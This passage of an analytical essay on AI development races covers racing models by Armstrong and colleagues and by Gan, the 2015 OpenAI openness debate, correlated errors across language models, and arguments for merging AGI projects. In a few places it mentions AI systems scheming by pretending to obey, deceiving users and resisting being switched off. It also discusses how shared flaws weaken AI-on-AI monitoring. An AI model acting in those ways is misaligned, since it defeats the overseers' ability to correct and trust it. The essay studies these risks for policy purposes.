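When enmity between the teams (*e*) and the importance of skill (*µ*) are both 1, each team takes half the possible precautions, and the risk of disaster is 50%. If enmity falls to 0.5, both teams take every precaution and the risk falls to zero. If enmity stays at 1 but the importance of skill falls to 0.5, each team takes a quarter of the precautions and the risk rises to 75%.

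In this model, a lab has an enmity of 1 if its staff sincerely believe that a rival's AGI would be a catastrophe, even if they feel no hatred or greed. The pessimism Zarkesh describes is therefore dangerous in itself, because it makes a well-meaning lab willing to take more risks.

Armstrong and colleagues then give the teams more information. If each of two teams knows only its own capability *x*, it chooses a safety level of *x*/(1 + *e*), so a weak team takes more risk than a strong one. If both teams also know each other's capability, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by *e*. At an enmity (*e*) of 1, a leader that is 0.1 ahead chooses a safety level of only 0.1, because at any higher level the runner-up could overtake it by dropping its own precautions.

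The formulas give the following risks of disaster when *µ* = 1.

| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Two teams, enmity 1** | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| **Two teams, enmity 0.5** | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| **Five teams, enmity 1** | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| **Five teams, enmity 0.5** | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Lower enmity reduces the danger in every column. Teams are always safest when they know nothing about their own or one another's capabilities, a result that surprised Armstrong and colleagues. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks, and so does a leader who can see a rival close behind. Letting teams see one another's capabilities can be more dangerous than letting each see only its own, but it is safer when enmity is moderate and skill matters little.

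Extra teams usually add danger, but they can reduce it when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team seldom beats several rivals. With *µ* = 5 and enmity 0.5, the risk falls from 3.0% with two teams to 1.3% with five.

Today's labs are fairly close to the case of full information, because public tests rank their AI systems within days of release, though a lab can still hide a better one in-house. The model suggests that a leader in this position can be only as careful as its lead allows. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026), a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, argues that Anthropic plans to race to the most capable AI it can control and then spend its lead on safety research. CA23 expects that lead to be less than a month.

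In the same model, a believable promise of safety from one team could reduce the risk, a possibility Armstrong and colleagues didn't pursue. Suppose one of two teams promises full safety and the other believes it, with *µ* and enmity both at 1 and neither team knowing its own or the other's capability. The other team then has an easier race and less reason to take risks, so its best choice is to raise its safety from 0.5 to about 0.82, and the overall risk falls from 50% to 12%. The team that made the promise also does better than before, but it would do better still by secretly breaking the promise, and outsiders can seldom see corner-cutting. With a third lab in the race, the two that had promised nothing would also still have each other to beat.

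### What a month of delay is worth

Armstrong and colleagues treat the race as a single contest in which only the winner's AI is dangerous. Gan's November 2026 model covers several labs over a period of months, and any lab's work can cause a catastrophe. The period begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab divides its computing power between capability research, safety research and serving customers, in shares of 50%, 5% and 45% at full speed.

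Danger comes both from using a capable model and from training a stronger one whose properties nobody yet knows. Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces both dangers. In Gan's baseline, a year of research cuts the danger at every later stage to about 36% of what it would have been. A lab that slows down knows more about how to handle each new capability when it reaches it, but it also spends longer exposed to the danger of using the models it already has.

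Gan measures danger as a cumulative hazard, *H*, which is the sum of the monthly rates of catastrophe over the period. The probability of catastrophe is 1 − *e*^(−*H*), where *e* here is the mathematical constant, about 2.718. For example, a hazard of 1% a month adds up to 0.12 over a year, which gives a probability of about 11%.

Suppose one of *N* equal labs is deciding whether to delay by a month. If every lab did so, the cumulative hazard would fall by *V*.

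1. If only this lab waits, the hazard falls by *V*/*N*, because its models carry one *N*th of the danger.
2. Waiting costs the lab *r*, the monthly discount rate, because its earnings arrive later.
3. Waiting also lowers its chance of winning the commercial prize. This costs *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*/*N*, where *κ* measures how much a head start improves a lab's odds and *π* is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain.
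4. The lab accepts the delay only if the benefit is at least as large as the two costs. Multiplying everything by *N* gives the condition:

*V* ≥ *Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*

Gan calls the right-hand side the racing hurdle. The baseline has three labs, *r* = 0.25% a month, *κ* = 0.075 and *π* = 0.5. At this *κ*, a year's head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by about 2.5. The hurdle is then 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3% a month.

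A common rule is a limit that binds every lab at once, so all the labs wait together. The hazard falls by the whole of *V* and no lab falls behind, so the only cost is that earnings come later. The hurdle is therefore *r*, or 0.25% a month. A racing lab requires 33 times as much added safety to justify a month's delay as the labs would require if they decided together.

In Gan's baseline, the probability of catastrophe is 75%. An extra month at all three labs would cut the hazard by 8.3% and lower that probability to about 73%. Each racing lab would refuse to contribute its month for a smaller reduction.

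| | Computing power for capability research | Length of the period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Three labs racing** | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| **Three labs, no prize for speed** | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| **Common rule, delay of at most a year** | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| **Common rule, no limit on delay** | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

A research share of 0.06% is less drastic than a complete halt, because Gan assumes that a lab's computing power doubles every six months. Over 69 months it grows nearly 3,000-fold, so by the end 0.06% of it is more than everything the lab owned at the start. It is still hard to imagine governments or shareholders agreeing to such a small share. The rule that allows a one-year delay, which leaves the risk at 47%, is probably closer to something they might accept.

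### If one lab slows down

Suppose one of the three labs adopts the 0.06% share while its rivals choose freely. The rivals cut their research from 50% to 35% of computing power, partly because they now have one fewer serious competitor. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. That is 27% of the reduction if all three followed the rule. If one lab instead makes a milder cut, to 10%, the risk falls to 68%, compared with 52% if all three do.

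Cutting the chance of catastrophe by 18 points would still be an enormous achievement for one company, so the result hardly shows that restraint is pointless. But that restraint would be hard to fund. By Gan's formula for arrival dates, the two rivals would finish after about 20 months and the careful lab after 69, so the careful lab would need investors willing to fund its computers for about four years after it had lost the race.

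A lab that slows down also can't count on its rivals to follow. In the baseline, a very small slowdown by one lab leaves the others' pace unchanged. If the prize were slightly smaller relative to the labs' other value, the same slowdown would make them speed up. *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes how company heads responded to the alarm over Coxon's resignation by calling for a slowdown. The rivals' incentives help explain this response, since a chief executive can sincerely want everyone to slow down and still refuse to go first.

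The hurdle rises with the number of labs, from 5.0% a month with two to 8.3% with three and 10.6% with four. Two racing labs put 11% of their computing power into capability research and face a 53% risk, while four put in 95%, the most the model allows, and face an 81% risk. In a separate 2026 model, Ethan Bueno de Mesquita and co-authors also found that splitting resources among more labs shifts the labs towards speed.

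To compare different numbers of labs, Gan holds the total danger at any given pace fixed and divides it among them. If each new lab adds its own danger instead, each may race less hard as the number grows, but the total risk still rose in every case Gan calculated, from one lab to five.

### Publishing everything, or spending more on safety

In the model, the race would also end if every lab published its capability findings immediately. No lab could then get ahead by moving faster. Each lab's research would also advance all the labs together, so each would weigh the full danger against its own gain. Research would fall to the same level as under a common rule, without anyone having to enforce a limit.

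This is nearly the opposite of Anthropic's early precaution of keeping most of its capabilities research secret. Both policies can make sense, because a lab that publishes alone gives its methods to rivals who keep theirs hidden, and in the model, publishing helps only if every lab publishes everything. Gan adds that real releases come late, that labs would keep some research private, and that foreign rivals could read whatever the labs published, any of which would restore a reason to race.

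Extra safety work reduces risk less when labs can choose their own speed. If each lab must spend 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%, the racing labs raise capability research to 75%. The risk falls from 75% to 54%, whereas the same safety work under a common rule would reduce it to 4%. Labs would also speed up if safety methods improved. If safety research became 25% more productive, the risk would fall to 63% at the old pace, but only to 66% once the labs sped up. For this reason, Gan expects the voluntary White House accord of September 2026, which covers safety audits but not speed, to leave the race as fast as before.

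Safety research remains worthwhile in Gan's model, but competition leads labs to use about a quarter to a third of the gain from better methods to move faster. Drivers who buy better brakes and then drive faster do the same, though most of them are still safer than they were.

### How far to trust the numbers

Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. Both are inputs to a scenario, not estimates of what will happen. The 50% research share is also an assumption. Gan chose the value of *κ* that makes racing labs settle on exactly that share, so the model shows what would follow if labs valued a head start this much, but it isn't evidence that real labs do.

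The results change a good deal if the danger is lower. If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, the racing hurdle is 1.7% a month, about seven times the hurdle under a common rule. The rule would then lower the risk to about 4%, a reduction of 21 percentage points instead of 69. If the probability at full speed is below about 12%, no value of *κ* reproduces the 50% share, because impatience and the hazard externality alone would make labs go faster than that. Surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5 to 10% for comparable disasters, though those figures don't assume a full-speed race.

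Gan attributes most of the problem to the contest for the prize, but the prize's share depends on which cause is removed first. Removing the prize for speed first closes 91% of the gap in risk between racing and a common rule. Removing it after each lab has to count all the danger from its own research closes only 39% of the gap. The average of the two is 65% in the baseline and 44% at the lower level of danger. The order matters because the two causes multiply each other, since a lab that ignores two thirds of the danger it creates will take greater risks for any prize.

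Gan assumes that safety researchers learn steadily over time, whatever models they have to study, and the value of delay depends on this. If they learned nothing in the extra months, delay would only prolong the danger, and even a common rule wouldn't slow anyone down. Anthropic justifies working at the frontier partly by arguing that some safety research needs highly capable models. If that is right, researchers may learn less during a pause than Gan assumes, at least once they have learned what they can from existing models.

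The labs in Gan's model also choose one pace at the start and keep to it, with a fixed share of computing power for safety. Real companies can watch their rivals and adjust, as the two firms do in a 2026 model by Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh. Gan's percentages are less secure than the broad finding that shared danger and a prize for speed make labs go faster than they would if they chose together.

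### Labs that want more than the prize

In Gan's model, labs consider the loss of their own businesses in a catastrophe but not the loss of other people's lives. A lab that is sincere about its mission should therefore go more slowly than the model predicts.

Gan calculates what happens when each lab counts all the danger its own research adds to the industry but still competes for the prize. The hurdle falls from 8.3% to 2.75% a month, and the risk falls from 75% to 33%. Labs that also counted harm to the public would slow down further. If every lab gave a catastrophe 33 times its baseline weight, the racing hurdle would fall to 0.25%, the same as under a common rule. That weight is modest for anyone who thinks AI could kill everyone, since it treats the end of humanity as only 33 times as bad as the loss of one company.

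The leading labs haven't slowed to anything like that pace. Their leaders may think the danger is much smaller than 75%, or that they would learn little from delay. Fear of a careless rival may also make winning worth more to them than the money it brings, which counts as a larger prize in the model. If the prize rises from half to three quarters of what the labs stand to gain, they put 95% of their computing power into capability research and the risk rises to 81%.

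Anthropic has made some decisions that are hard to explain if competition always defeats good intentions. Zarkesh credits it with delaying its next large training run, moving a substantial number of capabilities researchers to safety work, and letting outside evaluators work inside the company. Mowshowitz, who often criticises Anthropic, agrees in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) that it sometimes acts well "at substantial cost".

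Zarkesh nevertheless doubts that the company's overall effect has been good and thinks its distrust of rivals has made cooperation harder. In November 2026 OpenAI published figures, normally kept secret, on how well its base models predict text. Zarkesh took this as a sign of good faith, but acknowledged that OpenAI might also prefer a slowdown based on that measure. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the value of such openness depends on enmity. When *µ* = 1, two teams with an enmity of 1 gain nothing by showing each other their capabilities, but at an enmity of 0.5 doing so lowers the risk from 56% to 42%.

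## The case for many projects with different designs

In the models in the previous section, an extra lab usually adds danger because it gives every other lab a reason to hurry. Supporters of many projects can accept this and still prefer them to a single one. They argue that nobody would be able to stop a lone AGI project if its leaders abused their power or its design turned out to be flawed.

### OpenAI's argument in 2015

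OpenAI's founders made this argument when they launched the organisation in December 2015, though Altman had first proposed a single large project. In May of that year, he told Musk by email that humanity would almost certainly develop AI whatever anyone did, so it would be good if "someone other than Google" developed it first, and he suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" (*OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*). The founders later discussed over dinner whether a few AI systems under big corporations would be safer than many independent ones. They chose many, which could act as checks and balances on each other, according to an account that Greenspun (2023) quotes in *Elon Musk and the founding of OpenAI*.

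In an interview quoted in Scott Alexander's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), the journalist Steven Levy asked Musk and Altman whether giving AI away would help a "Dr. Evil". Altman replied that most people are good and together they restrain the bad ones. He expected many AIs to stop the occasional bad actor in the same way, but thought nothing could counteract a single AI vastly more powerful than everything else. Musk thought the best defence against misuse was to "empower as many people as possible to have AI".

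Alexander answered within days by imagining a race between Dr. Good, who tests her AI for as long as it takes, and Dr. Amoral, who doesn't bother. Dr. Amoral is faster, so Dr. Good can win only if the best researchers join her and keep her ahead. If she publishes her work before she has finished testing, Dr. Amoral can download it and switch it on, so openness lets the least careful person decide when it is first run.

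Alexander accepted that OpenAI's plan made sense if AI improved slowly and people could easily control it. But he feared a "hard takeoff", in which AI goes from well below human ability to far above it in perhaps a month. The first AI to take off would then have no equals to restrain it, even if many labs had been trying to build one.

OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever conceded part of this in an email that the programmer Simon Willison reproduces. Sutskever wrote that if a hard takeoff was coming and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would help an unscrupulous builder with a lot of hardware. He expected OpenAI to become less open as AGI approached, and it did.

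The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the fullest reply in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). If every developer has the same algorithms, they will finish closer together, and the leader will lose its place if it stops for six months of safety work or uses a safety method that makes its AI a hundred times slower. With enough teams near the front, at least one will probably go ahead without adequate safeguards. In Gan's model, by contrast, publishing everything at once removes the reason to race, but only if every lab does it.

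Bostrom also noted that openness might defeat its own purpose, because AIs built from the same template may all contain the same flaw, and free code makes it easier for labs to copy one another instead of inventing their own methods. OpenAI's original plan to put AI in many hands would have given some protection against a tyrant, but much less against a mistake in a design that everyone was using.

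Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, described a continuing disagreement among safety researchers on the question, and thought many people were right to fear concentrating the power to create AGI in a few hands.

### Four reasons to want many projects

The case for many projects combines four claims, and a person can believe any one of them without the others.

One argument for many projects is that no person or company should gain unchecked power. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, objects that researchers can increasingly reach the frontier only with the permission of a few people at a few private companies. Brooks (2025), in *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier*, warns of "digital feudalism", in which people depend on services that they can't inspect, adapt or control. Alexander was fairly relaxed about this in 2015 because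 he expected governments to break up any company that grew too strong. A later post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, *Open Questions On Open Weights*, gives the worry more weight. It suggests that AI which users truly own could make the difference between their becoming "free yeomen" and "corporate serfs", but also notes that such AI would make some crimes easier.

This claim depends on there being many owners, whether or not their designs differ. Ten companies running the same AI would still limit one another's power, at least while the AI did what they wanted.

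Another argument for many projects is that different designs fail differently, so a flaw in one need not appear in the rest. In *AI Safety and Competition*, the economists Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) warn that nearly all AI systems may inherit the same biases from a few widely used models. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compare this to ecology, where variety protects a system only if its members respond differently to the particular thing that goes wrong. Growing ten crops, for example, does not protect against drought if they all need the same rainfall.

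Altman's reply to Levy rested on a stronger claim, that good AI systems can catch or outweigh bad ones. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern neural networks, has argued that smarter, well-behaved AIs would stop badly behaved ones, much as police stop criminals. Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer, is far more worried about AI than LeCun but also hopes to use one kind of AI to guard against another. In 2025 Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit, to develop a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict without pursuing goals of its own. It could block another AI's action if it judged the action too likely to cause harm.

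The last claim is that trying more approaches will lead to a safe one sooner. If each of five approaches independently had a 20% chance of producing a safe design, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 67%. Konwinski, who calls safety "error correction", similarly wants many more scientists to be able to look for the errors. But finding a safe design helps only if the other labs adopt it, and they may not if it is slower or more expensive.

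Few projects are trying a very different design. LawZero is one. Another is Advanced Machine Intelligence, which LeCun founded after leaving Meta. It works on "world models", which learn to predict how a situation will change instead of which word comes next. The labs at the top of the Artificial Analysis index all sell large language models, so anyone who wants a variety of designs at the frontier would have to create it, not just preserve the present set of competitors.

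### Five projects, one in ten

Suppose there are five AGI projects, each with a 10% chance of producing a dangerous system. If their failures are independent, the chance that all five systems are safe is 0.9⁵, or 59%, and the chance that at least one is dangerous is 41%. The chance that most of them (three or more) are dangerous is only 0.9%, and the chance that all five are dangerous is 0.001%.

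If the failures are fully correlated, the five projects' systems are either all safe or all dangerous, so all three figures are 10%.

Real projects are probably somewhere in between. The simplest model is that all five share a single outcome with some probability, and otherwise succeed or fail independently.

| | At least one is dangerous | Most are dangerous | All are dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
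| **Independent** | 41% | 0.9% | 0.001% |
| **One-in-five chance of a shared outcome** | 35% | 2.7% | 2.0% |
| **Even chance of a shared outcome** | 25% | 5.4% | 5.0% |
| **Fully correlated** | 10% | 10% | 10% |

A single project has a 10% chance of disaster. Whether five are safer depends on how many dangerous systems it takes to cause a disaster. If the safe systems can hold off a minority of dangerous ones, five independent projects cut the risk from 10% to 0.9%. If a single dangerous system is enough, five projects raise the risk to 41%.

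When one dangerous system is enough to cause disaster, five different designs are worse than five copies of one design, because each new design adds another way to fail. The claim that designs fail differently supports the case for many projects only if good systems can restrain bad ones.

Even slight similarity between projects makes the worst outcome much more likely. If there is a one-in-five chance that all five systems share the same outcome, the chance that all five are dangerous rises from 0.001% to 2%, which is 2,000 times as high. Almost all of that 2% comes from the chance of a common flaw, so adding a sixth or a sixtieth project of the same kind would hardly reduce it.

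The table assumes that competition doesn't make each project more dangerous, although the previous section gave good reasons to think it does. If a disaster requires three dangerous systems and failures are independent, five projects remain safer than one until racing raises each project's chance of producing a dangerous system from 10% to about 25%. If one dangerous system is enough, five projects are already riskier than one, and racing adds to the risk.

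### How alike are today's AI systems?

The leading labs build their models in similar ways. They mostly use the transformer, a type of neural network that Google invented, and train it first on huge quantities of text, much of it from the public web. They then adjust it with feedback from people and from other AI systems. Researchers move between labs and take ideas with them, as founders of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence did when they left OpenAI. Some labs also train on other models' answers. In 2025 the Chinese lab DeepSeek released versions of Alibaba's and Meta's models that it had trained on answers from its own model. Labs keep most of their training data secret, so outsiders can't tell exactly how much of it overlaps.

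Researchers can, however, compare the mistakes that different models make. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. In one dataset, with 71 models and about 14,000 questions that each had three wrong answers, pairs agreed 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen wrong answers at random. In a second dataset, with 349 models and about 12,000 questions that usually had more options, pairs agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

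Models from the same company made more similar mistakes. More accurate models did too, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. Both effects appeared in both datasets, though company mattered more in the larger one and accuracy mattered more in the smaller. The link with accuracy is a problem for anyone relying on variety, because the most capable systems could do the most harm.

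Chance is a fairly easy baseline to exceed here, because some wrong answers are much more tempting than others and two strangers might choose the same one. Tieman and Markou allow for this by estimating how often other models would agree on each question. They also measure how differently two models produce their answers by joining a response from each and compressing the result, as a computer does when it makes a zip file. If the two responses compress much better together than separately, they share a lot of structure. Tieman and Markou then subtract the part that the responses' length and mix of characters would explain.

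They compared 38 models in this way, using 100 open-ended prompts, and then tested the same models on ten unrelated sets of questions. Pairs that produced their answers more differently shared fewer wrong answers on all ten sets, though the relationship was modest (an average correlation of about −0.22). Groups of five models chosen for this kind of variety gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers by majority vote than equally capable groups. Choosing models whose answers differed only in meaning did not have the same benefit. So current models do vary in useful ways, but even deliberately selecting for that variety produced a fairly small improvement.

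The same pattern appears in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) gave 568 questions to GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, which come from the three leading companies. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with typically 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Part of this correlation may come from the events themselves, since a real surprise makes all sensible forecasters err in the same direction.

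A standard formula converts such a correlation into a number of independent opinions. If *n* estimates have an average correlation of *r*, they are worth

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent ones. With three forecasters and a correlation of 0.77, this comes to about 1.2. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) applied the same reasoning to 15 small models that were guessing rough quantities. Estimates from different models had a correlation of 0.59, so 30 of them were worth only 1.65 independent ones. Models from the same family were not noticeably more alike than the rest, which suggests that the companies' separate efforts had added little independence.

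Programming is closer to the situation that worries safety researchers, because engineers have long used separately written programs to guard against faults. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites an experiment by Nogueira and colleagues in which twelve models wrote programs for 224 problems. Programs by different models failed the same tests far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. A majority vote among five of them improved reliability less than half as much as it would have with independent programs.

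Shared mistakes also make it harder to use one AI to monitor another. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade another's answers, it overrated models less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given. It overrated models from its own company even more. An AI monitor would have the same problem if it tended to make the same mistakes as the system it was monitoring.

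None of these studies measured whether AI systems from different labs would share a dangerous goal, or would fail together when someone tried to control them, so a correlation of 0.77 between forecasting errors can't simply go into the table of five projects. Two AIs could make the same mistakes about history and still differ in whether they deceive their users, and similar training could produce the same bad motive in systems that seem quite different on tests. But anyone who treats five labs as five independent chances of safety assumes more independence than researchers have found anywhere they have looked.

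Labs could try to build more varied models. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) notes that diverse models are possible in theory, but that ordinary training often fails to produce them unless developers deliberately try. A company has little reason to do this on its own, because it would pay for a less proven method while much of the benefit would go to others.

### How likeness changes the race

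Similar technology can also affect when labs release their systems. Choi and colleagues model two equal firms that can each release an AI now or test it for a period first. If a firm releases an unsafe AI, it causes an accident, and the firm pays part of the cost and withdraws the product. If the firm waits, testing may reveal the fault before release, but a rival that has already released a safe AI will keep more than half the market.

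An example shows how similarity between AIs can change the outcome. Suppose that each AI has a 10% chance of being unsafe, and that testing catches every fault. A safe AI earns 1 for each period it has the market to itself, an accident reduces its owner's payoff by 10, and a firm that releases first keeps 62% of the market afterwards.

1. A firm that releases early and alone expects to make 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 10 = −0.1 in the first period. The two firms together would do best if both waited.
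2. Releasing first wins an extra 12% of the market later, but only if both AIs are safe. If the rival's AI is unsafe, testing will keep it off the market and the head start is worth nothing.
3. If the two technologies are independent, both are safe 81% of the time. The head start is worth 0.81 × 0.12 = 0.097, which doesn't quite cover the loss of 0.1.
4. If the technologies are identical, both are safe 90% of the time. The head start is then worth 0.108, so each firm releases early whatever it expects the other to do.

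With independent technologies, the firms in this example may both wait, but only if each trusts the other to wait. A firm that expects its rival to rush will rush too, because the early loss is smaller when two firms share the market. Choi and colleagues call this a race driven by the fear of missing out. Making the technologies different removes another cause of haste, but not this one.

Similarity can also have the opposite effect. If testing is unreliable and the technologies are identical, each firm can learn whether its own AI is safe by watching what happens when its rival releases. Each would then rather let the other go first, and both may hold back even when doing so lowers their joint profits. But Choi and colleagues find that society is better off if neither firm releases early, provided that an accident would do great harm to society and the later period doesn't count for much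 more than the present.

They recommend making firms liable for more of the harm they cause and reducing the advantage of being first. Public support for open-weight models could reduce that advantage by giving customers cheap alternatives, and more computing power for universities could encourage different approaches. Bostrom's warning about shared code suggests that supporting open-weight models could also reduce the variety of approaches, since a popular open-weight model may become the basis for everyone else's.

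The model is most useful for accidents that a company can survive and correct. It assumes that a company can withdraw an unsafe AI after one period and prevent any further damage. If an AI could resist being switched off, rivals would have no second period in which to learn from the mistake.

### Drawing from the urn

Bostrom later compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been harmless or useful, but one still in the urn might be black, meaning a technology that destroys any civilisation that discovers it. Critics of parallel projects apply this to AGI, treating each project as another draw. If each draw has a 10% chance of being black, the chance of at least one black ball is 41% after five draws, 65% after ten and 88% after twenty.

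Supporters can reply that the number of companies is a poor measure of the number of draws, or chances of building a catastrophic model. A single project would train one powerful model after another, and any of them could be the black ball. Merging five labs reduces the number of draws only if the merged project builds fewer systems than the five would have, which it might do once it had no rivals. Similar designs also reduce the effective number of draws, since five copies of one design are closer to one draw than to five.

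A more important reply is that a dangerous AI, unlike the black ball, need not lead to disaster if other AIs can contain it. With five independent projects and a 10% chance of danger in each, the safe systems would have to contain about 79% of the dangerous ones to bring the total risk down to the 10% of a single project. If they can contain more than that, five projects are safer than one. But if there is an even chance that the five share their flaws, the risk can't fall below 5% no matter how good the safe systems are at containment, because when shared flaws make all five dangerous, there is no safe system to contain them.

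Whether defenders could reach 79% depends on the weapon. Software companies can repair a flaw before most attackers find it, particularly if the defenders' AI is as good as the attackers'. Biological attacks may be harder to stop. Bostrom gives the example of an engineered organism that is cheap to make and extremely expensive to guard against. *Some thoughts on open-source AI (copied over from a recent twitter thread)*, a forum post that otherwise favours open source, predicts that attackers will gain the advantage in the long run because human bodies are so vulnerable and change so little. The balance also depends on timing. If a dangerous AI arrives a year before any comparable system, nothing can hold it back. Alexander raised this objection to OpenAI in 2015. Such a lead is less likely while the gaps between the leading labs are as small as they are today, but one lab could still suddenly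 pull ahead.

### Well-behaved AIs that crowd people out

Even if no project produces a dangerous system, people might still lose control. A company that lets its AI act immediately will tend to beat one that waits for a manager to approve each decision. To keep up, each owner may hand over a little more authority until people no longer decide much that matters, even if every AI does just what its owner asks. Jan Kulveit and co-authors called this danger "gradual disempowerment" in 2025.

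Bostrom had made a similar objection to the idea that AIs would keep one another in check. He pointed out that competition among humans did little to protect the other human-like species that once shared the planet with them. A balance of power among AIs might be stable and still exclude humans. Humans might resemble the small principalities of seventeenth-century Europe, which tried to survive by siding with whichever great power seemed likely to win.

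Supporters can answer that companies already compete without ruling their customers, because customers can go elsewhere and courts enforce the law. Many AIs competing to serve people could likewise offer them good terms. Bostrom takes this possibility seriously, but he doubts such an arrangement would last without a state strong enough to regulate the AIs. That state would probably need capable AI of its own, and its officials would face the same temptation to let the AI decide.

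One advantage of a single project is that it could keep people in charge of important decisions without losing business to a rival that didn't. Bostrom mentions a compromise in which one developer builds several AIs of equal strength to watch one another. These AIs would be easier to keep balanced than AIs built by rival companies, but they would be more likely to share a flaw, and they would all have the same owner.

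## The case for one project or a few

An AGI project with no close rival could keep people in charge of important decisions. It could also finish its tests, fix its security and wait for safety research to catch up, without losing customers to a competitor. Some supporters of this approach want a US government programme, and others want a laboratory or consortium that several countries share. A more limited proposal would merge only the largest training runs and leave the rest of the work to private companies.

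Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, of a research group that studies how society could handle the arrival of AGI, examined the idea in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), which they updated in March 2025. They came down tentatively against merging the Western labs. But some of the best arguments for a merger came from readers who commented on the copy of their post on the forum LessWrong, *Should there be just one western AGI project?*

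### What a merger could gain

When three labs release models every few weeks, each falls behind the others if it spends another month on tests. If the three merged into one project, the extra month would still delay the project's income, but no American rival would gain from it.

Pooling the labs' computers could also lengthen their lead over China. Suppose three equal American labs would each reach AGI in 24 months and a Chinese rival would take 30. If, as Gan assumes, quadrupling the computing power used for research only doubles its pace, combining the three labs' computers would make research about 1.7 times as fast. The merged project would finish in 14 months instead of 24, and the American lead would grow from 6 months to 16. The project could then spend a year on safety work and still finish first.

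Having fewer projects would also give thieves fewer targets. A model's weights are a computer file, so a spy who reaches them can copy years of work. One LessWrong commenter supposed that an attacker had a 50% chance of breaking into a single central project. If there were three labs, the attacker would have to divide their effort, which might cut the chance at each lab to 33%, but the chance of breaking into at least one would still be 70%. For three labs to be as secure overall as the central project, the chance at each would have to fall to about 21%. Labs also differ in how seriously they take security, and an attacker can pick the most careless.

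Finally, one project would be easier to oversee and, if necessary, to stop. A government that wanted a pause would have to persuade one group of managers instead of five. Another commenter imagined researchers noticing early signs of scheming, where an AI pretends to obey while pursuing other aims. In a merged project, they could study the problem before anyone trained a stronger model, but at one of several labs they would have to hope the others waited. The commenter who compared AGI projects to draws from Bostrom's urn wanted to inspect each new AI closely, use any trustworthy one to make the next one safer, and train nothing stronger until the risk was low.

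### How rivalry divides a fixed budget

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, give a mathematical version of the case for fewer competitors. Firms in their model divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while safety makes a disaster less likely but delays AGI. If more firms share the same total resources, the industry devotes a larger share to speed and a smaller share to safety.

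A much simpler contest shows why. Suppose a firm's chance of winning equals its share of all firms' spending on speed, and the chance that its AGI is safe equals the fraction of its own budget it spends on safety. The firm gains only if it wins and its AGI is safe.

1. Each of *N* equal firms spends a fraction *x* of its budget on speed. One of them considers raising *x* by a tiny amount *ε*.
2. Its spending on speed grows by a proportion *ε*/*x*. It already accounts for one *N*th of the total, so its chance of winning grows by a proportion (1 − 1/*N*)*ε*/*x*.
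3. The chance that its AGI is safe shrinks by a proportion *ε*/(1 − *x*).
4. The firm stops when the gain equals the loss, which happens at *x* = (*N* − 1)/(2*N* − 1).

In this contest, two firms would each spend 33% of their budgets on speed, three would spend 40%, and six would spend 45%. The share rises because a firm gains from speed by taking a win from a rival, and the more rivals it has, the more likely it is that one of them would otherwise win. The chance of disaster equals the share spent on speed, so merging six firms into two would cut it from 45% to 33%. A single firm would spend nothing on speed, but only because the contest ignores any losses from waiting.

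Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find a critical number of firms, below which a firm can expect to benefit from achieving AGI and above which firms race even though achieving it has a negative expected value. Suppose a safe AGI is worth 10 to the firm that builds it, a disaster is worth −20 to every firm, and any AGI has an even chance of causing one. Building AGI then has an expected value of −5 for the builder. But a firm that lets a rival build it can expect −10, because it would suffer from a disaster and gain nothing from a safe AGI. If three rivals are going ahead anyway, a fourth firm with a one-in-four chance of winning can expect −8.75 by joining them, which is better than staying out. With no rivals, it would not build AGI and would get zero.

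Dziuda told the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that firms would continue in such a race "because other firms are racing." Coxon and Marks gave a similar explanation from inside Anthropic. A selfish firm in this position also has a reason to ask for regulation, since a rule that binds every competitor would free it from a race it expects to leave it worse off.

The critical number also determines how extra resources affect the risk of disaster. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. When there are few firms, it can also make a disaster less likely, because firms spend some of the extra money on safety. Above the critical number, it makes a disaster more likely. One intuition is that a firm that could gain from a good outcome will spend money on protecting it, while a firm that expects to lose either way cares mostly about finishing first. A government that restricts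 chips when there are only a few labs could therefore make a disaster more likely. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain.

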